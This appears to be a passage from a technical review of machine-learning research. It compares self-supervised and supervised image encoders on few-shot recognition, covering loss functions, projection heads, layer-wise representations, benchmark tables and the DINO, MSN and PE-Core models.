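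The second standard was human error. In an earlier experiment, 2,750 people sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories as quickly as they could. Their answers, published as CIFAR-10H, show how often people mistake one category for another. Kataoka and colleagues ran a ten-way few-shot test on the same categories and calculated the rank correlation between the networks' confusions and the human ones. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of confusions have the same order from rarest to most common, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It does not reflect the total number of mistakes, which was far lower for people.

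| Network | Rank correlation with human confusions, across layers |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Supervised | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Untrained | 0.5 to 0.65 |

The supervised network's lower values came from its early layers. In the deeper ones it matched human confusions as well as SimCLR did.

The untrained networks in the table had random weights, so their agreement with people must come from the convolutional architecture and the photographs. Even random pattern detectors tend to give similar outputs for images with similar colours and outlines. For example, ships and aeroplanes often appear against blue, and cats and dogs have similar shapes.

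A correlation of 0.85 is less impressive given that untrained networks already reach about 0.6. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in the human ranking that each network accounts for, which is 25% to 42% for the untrained networks and 64% to 81% for the SimCLR network. Training still adds a lot, especially in the deep layers, where the untrained networks matched people least. But a network can roughly match human confusions with little ability to recognise anything. In tests by Sorscher and colleagues, an untrained ResNet-50 got only 56% right on pairs of categories, where guessing would get 50%.

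### Do infants learn this way?

Kataoka and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain how infants form categories before they learn language. They argue that if a network can develop human-like categories without labels, a brain might too, and that some of the categories in our languages might reflect distinctions people could already see. They don't claim that the brain uses contrastive learning.

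The experiment shows that a network can reach human-like confusions without labels, but it gives much weaker evidence about how infants learn. The people in CIFAR-10H were adults who had been using language for decades, and the supervised network's deep layers matched their confusions just as well. The comparison with people therefore doesn't favour either kind of learning.

The training images were also unlike an infant's experience. They were 32 by 32 pixels and came in equal numbers from a set of named categories. Infants see long, continuous scenes with many objects at once, and see a few of those objects far more often than the rest. *Position* (2026) argues that human supervision enters self-supervised learning when people select and prepare the data, and when they choose which changes to an image the network should ignore. In this experiment, people had chosen the images by category,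 even though the SimCLR network never received the labels.

The distortions are a further problem. Moving closer to an object has much the same effect as cropping, and tilting the head rotates the image, but Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge that some distortions, such as the colour changes, may have no natural counterpart. The colour changes matter because without them SimCLR can match two crops by colour alone. The researchers suggest that a brain could instead treat moments close together in time as positive pairs, but they did not train a network that way.

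*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) comes closer to an infant's situation. Its self-supervised networks learned from videos, including some from cameras worn by infants, with events in their original order. The videos went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp during training, to imitate how a baby's eyesight develops. These networks recognised objects more robustly than ones trained with standard self-supervised learning. This makes the infant hypothesis more plausible, but both sets of networks learned without labels, so the experiment doesn't show what labels would have added.

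Another difficulty is that infants might not need to learn all of these categories. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found category structure in the brains of two-month-olds. In a summary, Nature Asia (2026) describes this structure as similar to adults', including the distinction between animate and inanimate things, and says it is unclear how much comes from experience rather than being present at birth. The same question arises in a simpler form with the untrained networks. Kataoka and colleagues tested only one architecture, so we don't know how much the baseline would change with another.

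### Separating the labels from the loss

Cross-entropy and SimCLR differ in two ways at once. Cross-entropy uses labels, and it also has a different form, because it assigns each image to a category instead of comparing images with one another. Supervised contrastive learning makes it possible to separate the two effects. It compares images, as SimCLR does, but uses labels to treat all images of a category as positives:

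$$L(q) = \sum_{j\,:\,y_j = y_q} -\log \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\tau)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q\cdot k_{j'}/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is the network's output for one image, the $k_j$ are its outputs for the comparison images, and $y$ is an image's category.

Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, compared all three losses. For their few-shot tests, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on the 38,000 training images of miniImageNet and fitted logistic regression to its frozen features. Their self-supervised method was MoCo v2, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from a stored queue of recent outputs. They tested on miniImageNet's novel categories and on 12 other image collections, which included satellite photographs, chest X-rays and handwritten characters. The table shows 5-way, 5-shot accuracy:

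| Pretraining loss | Novel miniImageNet categories | Average of 12 other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 67.7% | 61.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| Cross-entropy and self-supervised | 76.1% | 63.7% |
| Supervised contrastive and self-supervised | 72.8% | 63.5% |

In the first two rows, the supervised network is almost five points better on new categories from the same collection, but the self-supervised one is about one point better elsewhere. The third row helps to explain why. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to supervised contrastive, raises accuracy by nearly three points in both columns. If we then remove the labels but keep the contrastive form, accuracy falls by 7.5 points on miniImageNet and by 1.6 on the other collections.

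So labels helped in both tests when the loss was contrastive. The self-supervised network beat cross-entropy on the other collections because the gain associated with the contrastive loss was larger than the drop in performance from having no labels.

Even that small lead is doubtful, because Islam and colleagues had trained the cross-entropy network with weaker image augmentation, as was customary. When they added colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, its average on the 12 datasets rose from 60.0% to 61.3%, level with the self-supervised network.

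The five-point gap on miniImageNet may not be typical either. Tian and colleagues ran a very similar test with 50-layer networks, and MoCo was less than one point behind the supervised network. Larger networks may make better use of unlabelled images, but this is only a guess because the two experiments also used different training settings.

Training on cross-entropy and the self-supervised loss together gave the best result in each column. The combined network used the stronger distortions, so the fair comparison on the 12 collections is with 61.3%, a gain of 2.4 points. Islam and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy erases differences between images of the same category, some of which are useful for other tasks, and that the self-supervised loss preserves them. In linear probes with many labels, transfer was best when the self-supervised loss had twice the weight of cross-entropy, and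 declined gradually at higher weights.

Munia and Nayla (2026) compared this kind of joint training with the usual sequence of self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning on labels in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*. Joint training made better use of data and training time, but the usual sequence was more reliable in specialised fields. Because fine-tuning changes the encoder, these results don't apply directly to tests with frozen features.

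### The projection head

Islam and colleagues also trained their contrastive networks with a projection head, which they later discarded, while their cross-entropy network had only a final linear layer on top of its features. The apparent effect of the contrastive loss could therefore be an effect of the head.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, tested this by adding a head to the cross-entropy network and removing it from the supervised contrastive one. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ran 5-way, 5-shot tests on the same 12 collections:

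| Pretraining loss | Without a projection head | With a projection head |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.8% | 71.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 59.2% | 71.6% |

Cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss are equally good when both are used with a projection head, but cross-entropy is far better when neither has one. The advantage of the supervised contrastive loss in the earlier study therefore probably came from its projection head.

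Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test of what labels add. They pretrained on 652 ImageNet categories, mostly living things, and tested on 348 categories of man-made objects. The self-supervised method was BYOL, a non-contrastive method in which a network learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. After 300 passes through the data, the frozen encoders scored as follows with linear probes:

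| Pretraining | Without a projection head | With a projection head |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| BYOL | 39.0% | 62.3% |

These probes used all the labelled training images of the new categories, so this was not a few-shot test, but the results show how misleading a standard comparison can be. BYOL normally has a head and cross-entropy does not, and in that comparison the network trained without labels scores almost eight points higher. When both have a head, the network trained with labels scores about two points higher.

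The head matters a lot even though it is later discarded, because it changes which layer the features come from. Cross-entropy loss trains a network to make each category compact at the layer just before the final one. Researchers take the features from that layer if the network has no head. Adding a head means they take features from an earlier layer, which can keep more of the variation within a category.

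Wang and colleagues measured this with a discriminative ratio, the average squared distance between centroids divided by the average variance within categories. It is roughly inversely proportional to the CDNV, so it grows as a network approaches neural collapse. When they trained a network without a head, the ratio on the known categories kept rising, but accuracy on the novel categories rose at first and then began to fall after about 210 passes.

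This seems to contradict Galanti, György and Hutter, who found that neural collapse can extend to new categories and help few-shot learning. The two findings are compatible if collapse helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, past some threshold, making the known categories more compact makes the novel ones harder to separate, and that this threshold is lower when the novel categories are less like the known ones. Man-made objects differ greatly from animals and plants, so the threshold may be low in their test.

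The head can be simple. In a shorter run of 100 passes, inserting only a normalisation step and a simple nonlinear function, with about 4,000 extra parameters, raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.5%, compared with 62.5% for a full head with 8.4 million parameters. *No Reason for No Supervision* (Sariyildiz, 2022) found that the head's design controls a trade-off between accuracy on the training categories and performance on other tasks. One of its supervised networks did better than DINO on ImageNet and set a record for transfer at the time.

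### Four losses with everything else matched

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti controlled more of these factors in their 2025 experiments. They trained a ResNet-50 with four losses, using the same distortions and including a projection head even for cross-entropy. Their tests required the classifier to choose among all the categories in each collection:

| Pretraining loss | miniImageNet, centroid rule | miniImageNet, linear probe | CIFAR-100, centroid rule | CIFAR-100, linear probe |
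|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no labels | 60.8% | 65.3% | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| Same-category negatives deleted | 63.9% | 72.6% | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | 74.8% | 76.0% | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 75.2% | 74.0% | 67.4% | 68.0% |

The last two rows both make full use of the labels but differ in the form of the loss. Their scores are within about three points of each other, and neither is always ahead. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the form of the loss matters little once both networks have a head.

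Labels matter much more here. Adding labels while keeping the contrastive form (first row to third) raises accuracy by 14 points with the centroid rule on miniImageNet and by 4 points with a linear probe on CIFAR-100. The second row shows that labels can help in two ways. On miniImageNet, the linear probe gains most when the loss stops pushing images of the same category apart. The centroid rule gains most when the loss also pulls them together, presumably because that rule depends more on compact categories.

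These gains are for known categories, as was the gap that Luthra, Yang and Galanti found with 100 labelled images per category. The gains on novel categories are probably no larger. Islam and colleagues found that adding labels to a contrastive loss added 7.5 points on novel categories from the same collection, but only 1.6 on other collections. The experiments used different networks and numbers of categories, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that labels help most with the distinctions they describe.

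### How the two kinds of network differ from layer to layer

Kataoka's SimCLR network was about equally accurate at all depths, but this isn't true of all self-supervised networks. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) reports that a BYOL network's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 52.6% at the third of four stages to 64.1% at the fourth and 69.7% at the final output. Kataoka's late layers may have had less to add because the images were small and there were only 50 training categories.

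Wang and colleagues also tested their networks stage by stage, and their results differ from Kataoka's in the first and last stages. In the last stage, their ordinary supervised network got worse, whereas Kataoka's kept improving. The projection head can explain this, because Kataoka's supervised network had the same extra layers on top as the SimCLR network. When Wang and colleagues added a head to their supervised network, it also improved through the last stage.

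The results for the early stages are harder to reconcile. Kataoka and colleagues found that self-supervised features were better there, while Wang and colleagues found that supervised ones were better in each of the first four stages. One possible reason is that the readouts differed. Wang and colleagues' linear classifier, trained on many labelled images, can learn to ignore directions in which every category varies widely, but the centroid rule with ten images cannot. Early supervised features may therefore contain the necessary information in a form that the centroid rule uses badly. Applying both readouts to the same networks would test this.

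The early layers may not differ much in larger networks. Islam and colleagues compared ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. In the first three stages, networks trained with different losses scored above 0.9. In the final stage, the score was 0.47 between the cross-entropy and self-supervised networks, and 0.42 between the cross-entropy and supervised contrastive networks, although those last two were trained on the same labels.

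In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2024) measured how the shape of each category's representation changes with network depth. They showed pictures of 64 computer-generated objects to supervised ResNet-50s and seven self-supervised ones, all trained on ImageNet. In the late layers, the supervised networks reduced the size and dimension of each category more than the self-supervised networks did, but the correlation between category centres was similar in both.

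The supervised networks could therefore divide more categories into arbitrary groups with a flat boundary, but their few-shot learning does not improve to the same degree. In the signal-to-noise formula, a smaller category raises the signal, but a lower dimension makes a centroid estimated from a few images less reliable. These effects partly cancel, which may be one reason matched networks can have such different geometry but such similar few-shot scores.

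Kuoch and colleagues also found that the categories in macaque visual cortex were closer in size, dimension and relative position to those in the self-supervised networks than to those in the supervised ones. They caution that this doesn't mean the brain learns without supervision. St-Yves and colleagues had compared networks with human visual cortex and found no such advantage for a contrastive network.

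Late layers also differ in larger and more recent models. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) tested how well features match corresponding parts of objects in different photographs, such as the ears of two dogs. The best layer was rarely the last one. A supervised vision transformer and CLIP lost more accuracy after their best layer than DINOv3 did, and their final features often responded to irrelevant background. This resembles the late drop that Wang and colleagues saw without a projection head. However, these models also learned from very different images, so the objective may not be the cause.

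## How do large self-supervised and supervised models compare?

In 2019, a linear classifier trained on one labelled image per category was about 30 percentage points less accurate on self-supervised features than on supervised ones. By 2025, the largest self-supervised encoder was within about two points of the strongest competing encoders on most recognition tests that use all the labels.

Few-shot scores for current encoders are scarcer. With 16 labelled images per category, a small self-supervised encoder averages 86.2% across 11 image datasets, and an encoder of similar size trained on captions averages 88.0%. With one image per category, the difference is more than 20 points, but most of that is probably because the caption-trained encoder is also given the category names.

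Unlike the matched experiments, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of labels, because different teams trained the networks on different data. The models that compete with self-supervised ones have also changed, from networks trained on category labels in 2019 to today's strongest ones, which are trained on captions.

### The gap in 2019

Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained ResNet-50s without labels on up to 100 million photographs, using two early pretext tasks, colourisation and jigsaw puzzles. In the jigsaw task, the network receives nine shuffled patches of an image and has to identify their order from a list of up to 10,000.

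They then froze the networks and fitted linear support vector machines to a few labelled images per category, repeating each test with five random selections of images. On Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene, the self-supervised features scored about 30 points lower than the supervised ones with one labelled image per category, and about 20 points lower with all the labels.

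The 20-point figure seems to come from an unusually strong rival. With all the labels, the best layer of each network scored as follows:

| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on Places205 |
|---|---|
| Places205 labels | 62.3% |
| ImageNet labels | 52.5% |
| Colourisation, 100 million images | 45.4% |
| Jigsaw, 100 million images | 44.8% |
| Jigsaw, ImageNet images | 41.2% |
| None (random weights) | 16.6% |

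Only the network trained on Places205's own labels is about 20 points ahead of the self-supervised ones, and it has already trained on all the test categories. The network trained on ImageNet labels is a fairer comparison, and it is 7 to 11 points ahead. The 30-point gap may also come from a comparison with the Places205-trained network. If so, it also overstates how far behind self-supervised features were on novel categories.

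Choosing the best layer helped the self-supervised networks. In the last stage of the ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 37.4% for the jigsaw network trained on 100 million images, but rose from 50.8% to 52.5% for the network trained with ImageNet labels. The last stage of the jigsaw network had probably specialised in solving puzzles.

More images and harder puzzles both raised accuracy, but each further gain required several times as many images as the one before. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the pretext tasks were too easy for the models to benefit fully from so much data. Contrastive learning and related methods have since replaced both tasks, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

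### Thirteen self-supervised networks in 2020

The new methods closed much of the gap within a year or two. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 self-supervised networks with a supervised one on 40 tasks. All 14 were ResNet-50s trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, but only the supervised one used the labels.

The few-shot tests used the nearest-centroid rule in 600 five-way episodes per dataset. The table shows the results with 20 labelled images per class. DeepCluster-v2 sorts the images into clusters and trains the network to predict each image's cluster.

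| Collection | Supervised | Best self-supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 82.7% | 71.0% (BYOL) |
| Aircraft models | 68.9% | 62.7% (BYOL) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 81.1% (DeepCluster-v2) |
| Pet breeds | 98.3% | 95.7% (BYOL) |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 86.5% (DeepCluster-v2) |
| Food | 82.9% | 81.7% (DeepCluster-v2) |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 98.5% | 98.4% (BYOL) |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 96.3% | 96.3% (DeepCluster-v2) |
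| Flowers | 97.0% | 97.9% (BYOL) |
| Textures | 86.6% | 87.6% (BYOL and DeepCluster-v2) |

The supervised network has the highest score on eight of the ten collections, although its leads on Caltech101 and SUN397 are within the margins of error. The comparison favours self-supervised learning, because the right-hand column shows the best of 13 networks for each collection. Averaged over all ten, the supervised network scored 88.4%, and BYOL, the best single self-supervised network, scored 85.3%. With five labelled images per category, the averages were 83.3% and 79.2%.

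Some of the supervised network's lead may come from categories that were in its pretraining labels. ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, for example, so many of the pet breeds were not new to the network. This overlap is less likely to explain the largest leads, on cars and aircraft, since ImageNet's labels rarely distinguish one car or aircraft model from another.

On four collections that look less like ImageNet, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, several self-supervised networks beat the supervised one.

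The results on ordinary photographs were very different when Ericsson and colleagues used all the labels, fitting logistic regression to the frozen features and testing on all the categories of each collection at once. The supervised network was the best on only one of the 11 collections, the pet breeds, and averaged 73.8%, against 78.9% for DeepCluster-v2. On aircraft it fell from 6 points ahead of the best self-supervised network to 11 points behind, and on cars from 12 points ahead to 14 behind.

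The two tests differ in the number of labelled images, the classifier and the number of categories, so this comparison cannot show which difference reversed the ranking. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that the supervised network did badly on aircraft because it responded mainly to the sky around them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network did best on the same collection in the few-shot test.

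### Does ImageNet accuracy predict few-shot accuracy?

Developers often choose an encoder by its full-label score on ImageNet. Ericsson and colleagues found that this score predicted accuracy on other datasets well when all the labels were available. It predicted few-shot accuracy less well, especially on images unlike ImageNet's, and it did not correlate with few-shot accuracy on a dataset of skin lesions.

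The aircraft results show how the ranking can change even on ordinary photographs. InsDis and InfoMin are both contrastive methods, and SwAV is based on clusters:

| Network | ImageNet, all labels | Aircraft, all labels | Aircraft, 20-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsDis | 59.5% | 36.9% | 48.7% |
| InfoMin | 73.0% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% |

With all the labels, the models rank in the same order on aircraft as on ImageNet. In the few-shot test, InsDis scores 10 points higher than InfoMin, despite being almost 14 points worse on ImageNet, and BYOL scores almost 10 points higher than SwAV.

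Other teams had released these networks, so their training differed in more than the use of labels. The supervised network was trained for 120 passes through ImageNet, and the self-supervised ones for between 200 and 1,000. The supervised network also had no projection head. Wang and colleagues found that adding one raised a supervised network's few-shot accuracy by about four points on different datasets, so the supervised network might have had a larger lead with a projection head.

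### From one to thirteen labels per ImageNet category

The next advances came with vision transformers. Caron and colleagues tested DINO by fitting logistic regression to frozen features with 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per category. A small vision transformer with 21 million parameters reached 64.5% accuracy, while earlier self-supervised ResNet-50s had scored between 53% and 58%, even with the whole network fine-tuned. With 10% of the labels, the transformer reached 72.2%.

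Much of this improvement came from the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO scored 55.1% in the same frozen test with 1% of the labels, more than nine points below the transformer, despite having about as many parameters. The difference almost disappeared on Places205, where the two networks scored 46.5% and 46.3%, again with 1% of the labels. Comparing a self-supervised transformer with an older supervised ResNet-50 would therefore not separate the effect of the labels from that of the architecture.

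In *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*, Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022) tested their method, MSN, with as few as one labelled image per category. MSN combines DINO's approach with masking. It makes two altered views of an image and removes some patches from one. One encoder processes the incomplete view and a second processes the complete one. The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first's.

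MSN then compares each output with a set of learned reference points, and a softmax turns the similarities into a probability distribution. (Assran and colleagues call these points prototypes, but they are not averages of labelled images.) The loss is

$$L = H(p^+, p) - \lambda H(\bar p)$$

where $p$ is the distribution for the incomplete view and $p^+$ the one for the complete view. The first term is the cross-entropy between them, which is low when the first encoder can match the complete view despite the missing patches. The second term is the entropy of the average distribution over many images, with a weight of $\lambda$. It rewards the encoder for using all the reference points, which helps to prevent collapse. MSN never reconstructs the missing patches.

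Assran and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to one, two or five labelled images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table compares four methods that use the same base-sized transformer. One of them, iBOT, is similar to DINO but also predicts masked patches.

| Pretraining | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | 49.8% | 58.9% | 65.5% |
| iBOT | 46.1% | 56.2% | 64.7% |
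| DINO | 41.8% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| MAE | 8.2% | 25.0% | 40.5% |

Random guessing would get 0.1% right, so even the one-shot scores are high. Larger networks and smaller patches raised accuracy further, to 57.1% with one image per class and 72.4% with five.

MAE did far worse than the other three, even though Assran and colleagues fine-tuned its last block for the two- and five-image tests. It matched DINO at 83.6% when researchers fine-tuned the whole network on all of ImageNet's labels, so it is not a poor starting point in general. Its features seem to contain useful information in a form that a classifier cannot easily use with only a few examples. Assran and colleagues point to the pixel loss as a possible cause, because it makes the encoder preserve details that have little to do with categories.

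MSN still needed hand-picked distortions like those SimCLR had used, in addition to hiding patches. When its two views had the same crop and colours and differed only in their missing patches, accuracy with 1% of the labels was 7.0%, because the encoder could match the views by their colour statistics. Changing the colours of one view raised accuracy to 48.7%, and changing the crop and blur as well raised it to 52.3%.

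These ImageNet tests include no supervised network, and a fair comparison with one seems difficult because a network trained on ImageNet's labels has already had over a million labelled examples of the test categories. The self-supervised networks were trained on the same photographs without labels, so the categories were not novel for them either.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3 with all the labels

DINOv2 and DINOv3 extended the DINO approach beyond ImageNet. In August 2025, Siméoni and colleagues compared both with the strongest competing public models, using linear probes trained on the full labelled sets. ViT-22B is a supervised transformer with 22 billion parameters. Web-DINO is a self-supervised network with 7 billion, as is the largest DINOv3 model.

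| Encoder | Supervision | Pretraining data | ImageNet | Average of 12 smaller collections | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Category labels | 3–4 billion images | 89.5% | – | – |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 86 billion image-text samples | 89.3% | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | Over 40 billion image-text pairs | 89.1% | 93.7% | 82.7% |
| DINOv3 | None | 1.7 billion images | 88.4% | 93.0% | 89.8% |
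| DINOv2 | None | 142 million images | 87.3% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| Web-DINO | None | 2 billion images | 85.9% | 90.2% | 74.1% |

DINOv3 is about one point behind its rivals on ImageNet, though errors in ImageNet's labels may explain part of the gap. On a version with corrected labels, DINOv3 and the Perception Encoder both score 90.4%, SigLIP 2 scores 90.5% and ViT-22B scores 90.9%.

DINOv3 scored 1.5 points lower than the Perception Encoder on the 12 smaller collections, which cover scenes, objects and textures, but almost three points higher on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal species. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs of objects, DINOv3 scored 79.0%, compared with 80.2% for the Perception Encoder, 74.3% for ViT-22B and 66.4% for DINOv2.

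Siméoni and colleagues conclude that, for the first time, a self-supervised encoder has matched supervised and language-supervised encoders in image classification. This seems right for probes trained on all the labels, though the comparison with ViT-22B is somewhat uncertain because its scores come from a slightly different test procedure.

None of these are few-shot scores, including the often-quoted average of 93.0%. Ericsson and colleagues' results give a reason not to use them in place of few-shot scores, because on ordinary photographs the self-supervised networks did better than the supervised ones with all the labels but worse with only a few.

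### Few-shot scores in 2026

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues published true few-shot scores for DINOv3 in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026). They used 11 datasets, including ImageNet and most of those in the 2020 tests, with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Each test covered all of a dataset's classes at once, so the scores cannot be compared with five-way scores.

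All the encoders in the table are base-sized vision transformers with roughly 90 million parameters, and all the classifiers are linear. PE-Core is the general-purpose version of the Perception Encoder.

| Encoder | What the classifier uses | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| CLIP | Images | 45.8% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
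| CLIP | Images and names | 71.1% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| PE-Core | Images and names | 82.7% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

When neither classifier uses class names, DINOv3 beats CLIP by 16 points with one image and by 7 points with 16 images. But CLIP dates from 2021, and its image-only scores come from an earlier paper whose procedure may differ.

PE-Core is a more recent model to compare with DINOv3, but its classifier also receives the name of each category. Its text encoder maps a phrase such as "a photo of a heron" to a point in the same space as the images, so PE-Core can assign each photograph to the closest name without any labelled images. This classifies 79.7% of them correctly. DINOv3 has no text encoder, so its classifier has to learn the categories from labelled images alone.

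### How many images is a name worth?

Bensaid and colleagues measure the value of a name in labelled images. Suppose that the features of a category's images have variance $\sigma^2$ around the true centroid, and that the point for its name misses the centroid by a random error with variance $\tau^2$. The average $\bar x$ of $n$ images then has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so the estimated centroid becomes

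$$\hat c = \frac{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}\,\bar x + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\,t}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}} = \frac{n\bar x + \kappa t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $t$ is the point for the name. This is what we would get by adding $\kappa$ more images located exactly at $t$. A name is worth many images if the images are widely scattered or if the name lands close to the centroid.

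The model assumes that errors are equally large in all directions, which is not true of real features. The researchers therefore also tried different values of $\kappa$ and kept the one that gave the nearest-centroid rule its highest accuracy on validation images. The best value was 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and 8 for PE-Core. It was 1 for a larger DINOv2 network that other researchers had used just 12 million captions to pair with a text encoder after pretraining.

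With $\kappa = 8$, the name contributes eight ninths of the estimated centroid when there is one labelled image and a third when there are 16. This is why PE-Core's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 20.7 points to 1.8 as the number of images grows.

We can use the same numbers to roughly compare the visual features alone. If a class name helps as much as eight images, PE-Core with the name and one image has the equivalent of nine images. It scores 82.7%, while DINOv3 scores 83.1% with eight real images. With the name and eight images, PE-Core has the equivalent of 16 images and scores 86.6%, while DINOv3 scores 86.2% with 16 real images. So the two encoders' visual features appear to be about equally good for few-shot recognition. This estimate depends on a value of $\kappa$ from a different classifier, and testing PE-Core without names would be more reliable.

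Bensaid and colleagues also joined the features of two encoders into one longer list. The table shows how much accuracy rose with 16 labelled images when they added DINOv3's features to those of a language-supervised encoder:

| Language-supervised encoder | Gain from adding DINOv3 |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.5 points |
| SigLIP | 3.3 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 2.4 points |
| PE-Core | 1.9 points |
| PE-Core, larger version | 0.6 points |

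DINOv3 therefore captures a lot that CLIP misses but relatively little that the larger PE-Core misses. One possible reason is that DINOv3 uses fine detail better than CLIP does. On images filtered to leave only fine detail, DINOv3 kept 65% of its normal accuracy and CLIP kept 49%. PE-Core also started from a contrastive pretraining recipe tuned to produce strong visual features, which may be why DINOv3 adds less to PE-Core than to CLIP.

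### What else differs between the encoders

The gap fell from about 30 points to almost nothing, but this does not show that labels no longer matter, because the earlier and later comparisons used different kinds of rivals. Goyal and colleagues and Ericsson and colleagues compared self-supervised networks with networks trained on category labels, while the few-shot scores from 2026 compare DINOv3 with encoders trained on captions. Captions can name far more categories than ImageNet's 1,000 labels do, and they also describe colours, materials and settings. DINOv3 scored two points below PE-Core, but that is little evidence of how it would compare with a network trained on category labels at the same scale.

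The amount of training data also varies widely. The 2020 networks were trained on 1.28 million images and DINOv3 on 1.7 billion. The Perception Encoder processed 86 billion image-text samples, about 50 times the size of DINOv3's collection, though that count may include the same images many times.

The content of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. Goyal and colleagues found that, for recognising objects, pretraining on 14 million ImageNet photographs was as good as pretraining on 100 million photographs from the web. For recognising scenes, one million web photographs were as good as the 14 million from ImageNet. They attribute this to ImageNet's photographs mostly showing single objects, whereas the web photographs more often show whole scenes.

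Web-DINO has as many parameters as DINOv3 and learned from slightly more images, but scored almost 16 points lower on iNaturalist 2021. It also scored 12 points lower than DINOv2, which learned from one-fourteenth as many images. The choice of images is a likely cause here too, although the training methods differ in other ways.

DINOv2's developers started from existing image datasets and searched the web for similar images. According to Bensaid and colleagues, those starting datasets included the training images of nine of the 11 datasets in their few-shot benchmark. DINOv2's developers removed near-copies of the test images, but their search still gave the encoder many similar images to train on. DINOv3's developers used a similar search, but they have not listed its starting datasets or documented any removal of near-copies.

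This makes it hard to call the test categories novel. The same problem applies to the language-supervised encoders, because their training captions probably included the names of many of these categories.

Bensaid and colleagues provide some evidence that image selection is not the only reason for the good scores. They combined SigLIP with a version of Web-DINO whose developers had not searched for images similar to the benchmarks. This raised accuracy with 16 labelled images by 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 when SigLIP was combined with DINOv3. More than half of the benefit remained without the targeted search, although this Web-DINO network was over three times as large as DINOv3's.

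Network size also confounds the comparison. The ResNet-50s of 2020 had 23.5 million parameters, and the largest DINOv3 has about 300 times as many. The base-sized DINOv3 in the few-shot tests is closer in size to the models it is compared with, but its developers distilled it from the largest version. Its score therefore does not show what a network of that size could learn without distillation.

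*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) controls for size by comparing four families of transformers at 307 million parameters each. Where the probe is attached can also affect accuracy. For one of the four, called ViT, a probe on the final layer's output averaged 66.0% across 18 datasets, while a probe on an activation inside the same layer averaged 68.2%. This 2.2-point difference is larger than DINOv3's deficit to the Perception Encoder on ImageNet or on the 12 smaller collections.

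Large public encoders differ in so many uncontrolled ways that a gap of one or two points between them is weak evidence about the value of labels. The gap is more useful to someone who needs a good encoder and does not care why it works.

### Few-shot tests on sound

Audio research offers limited evidence on whether these findings are specific to images. In the tests of 13 self-supervised audio networks described earlier, Heggan and colleagues achieved the best few-shot results published up to then on some tasks, including recognizing spoken commands. Features learned without labels can therefore support few-shot recognition of sounds too.

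Few-shot accuracy on speech was also strongly correlated with the networks' results on other audio benchmarks. This resembles the link between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot accuracy on ordinary photographs. But all 13 networks were trained without labels, so the study does not show whether supervised pretraining on the same recordings would have done better.

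## Does the comparison change for unfamiliar categories and images?

Supervised features have their biggest advantage on categories that resemble the pretraining labels. In the main test of this, a supervised ResNet-50 with one labelled image per category beat a self-supervised one by six percentage points on novel categories close to the pretraining ones. The two performed almost equally well on the most distant categories.

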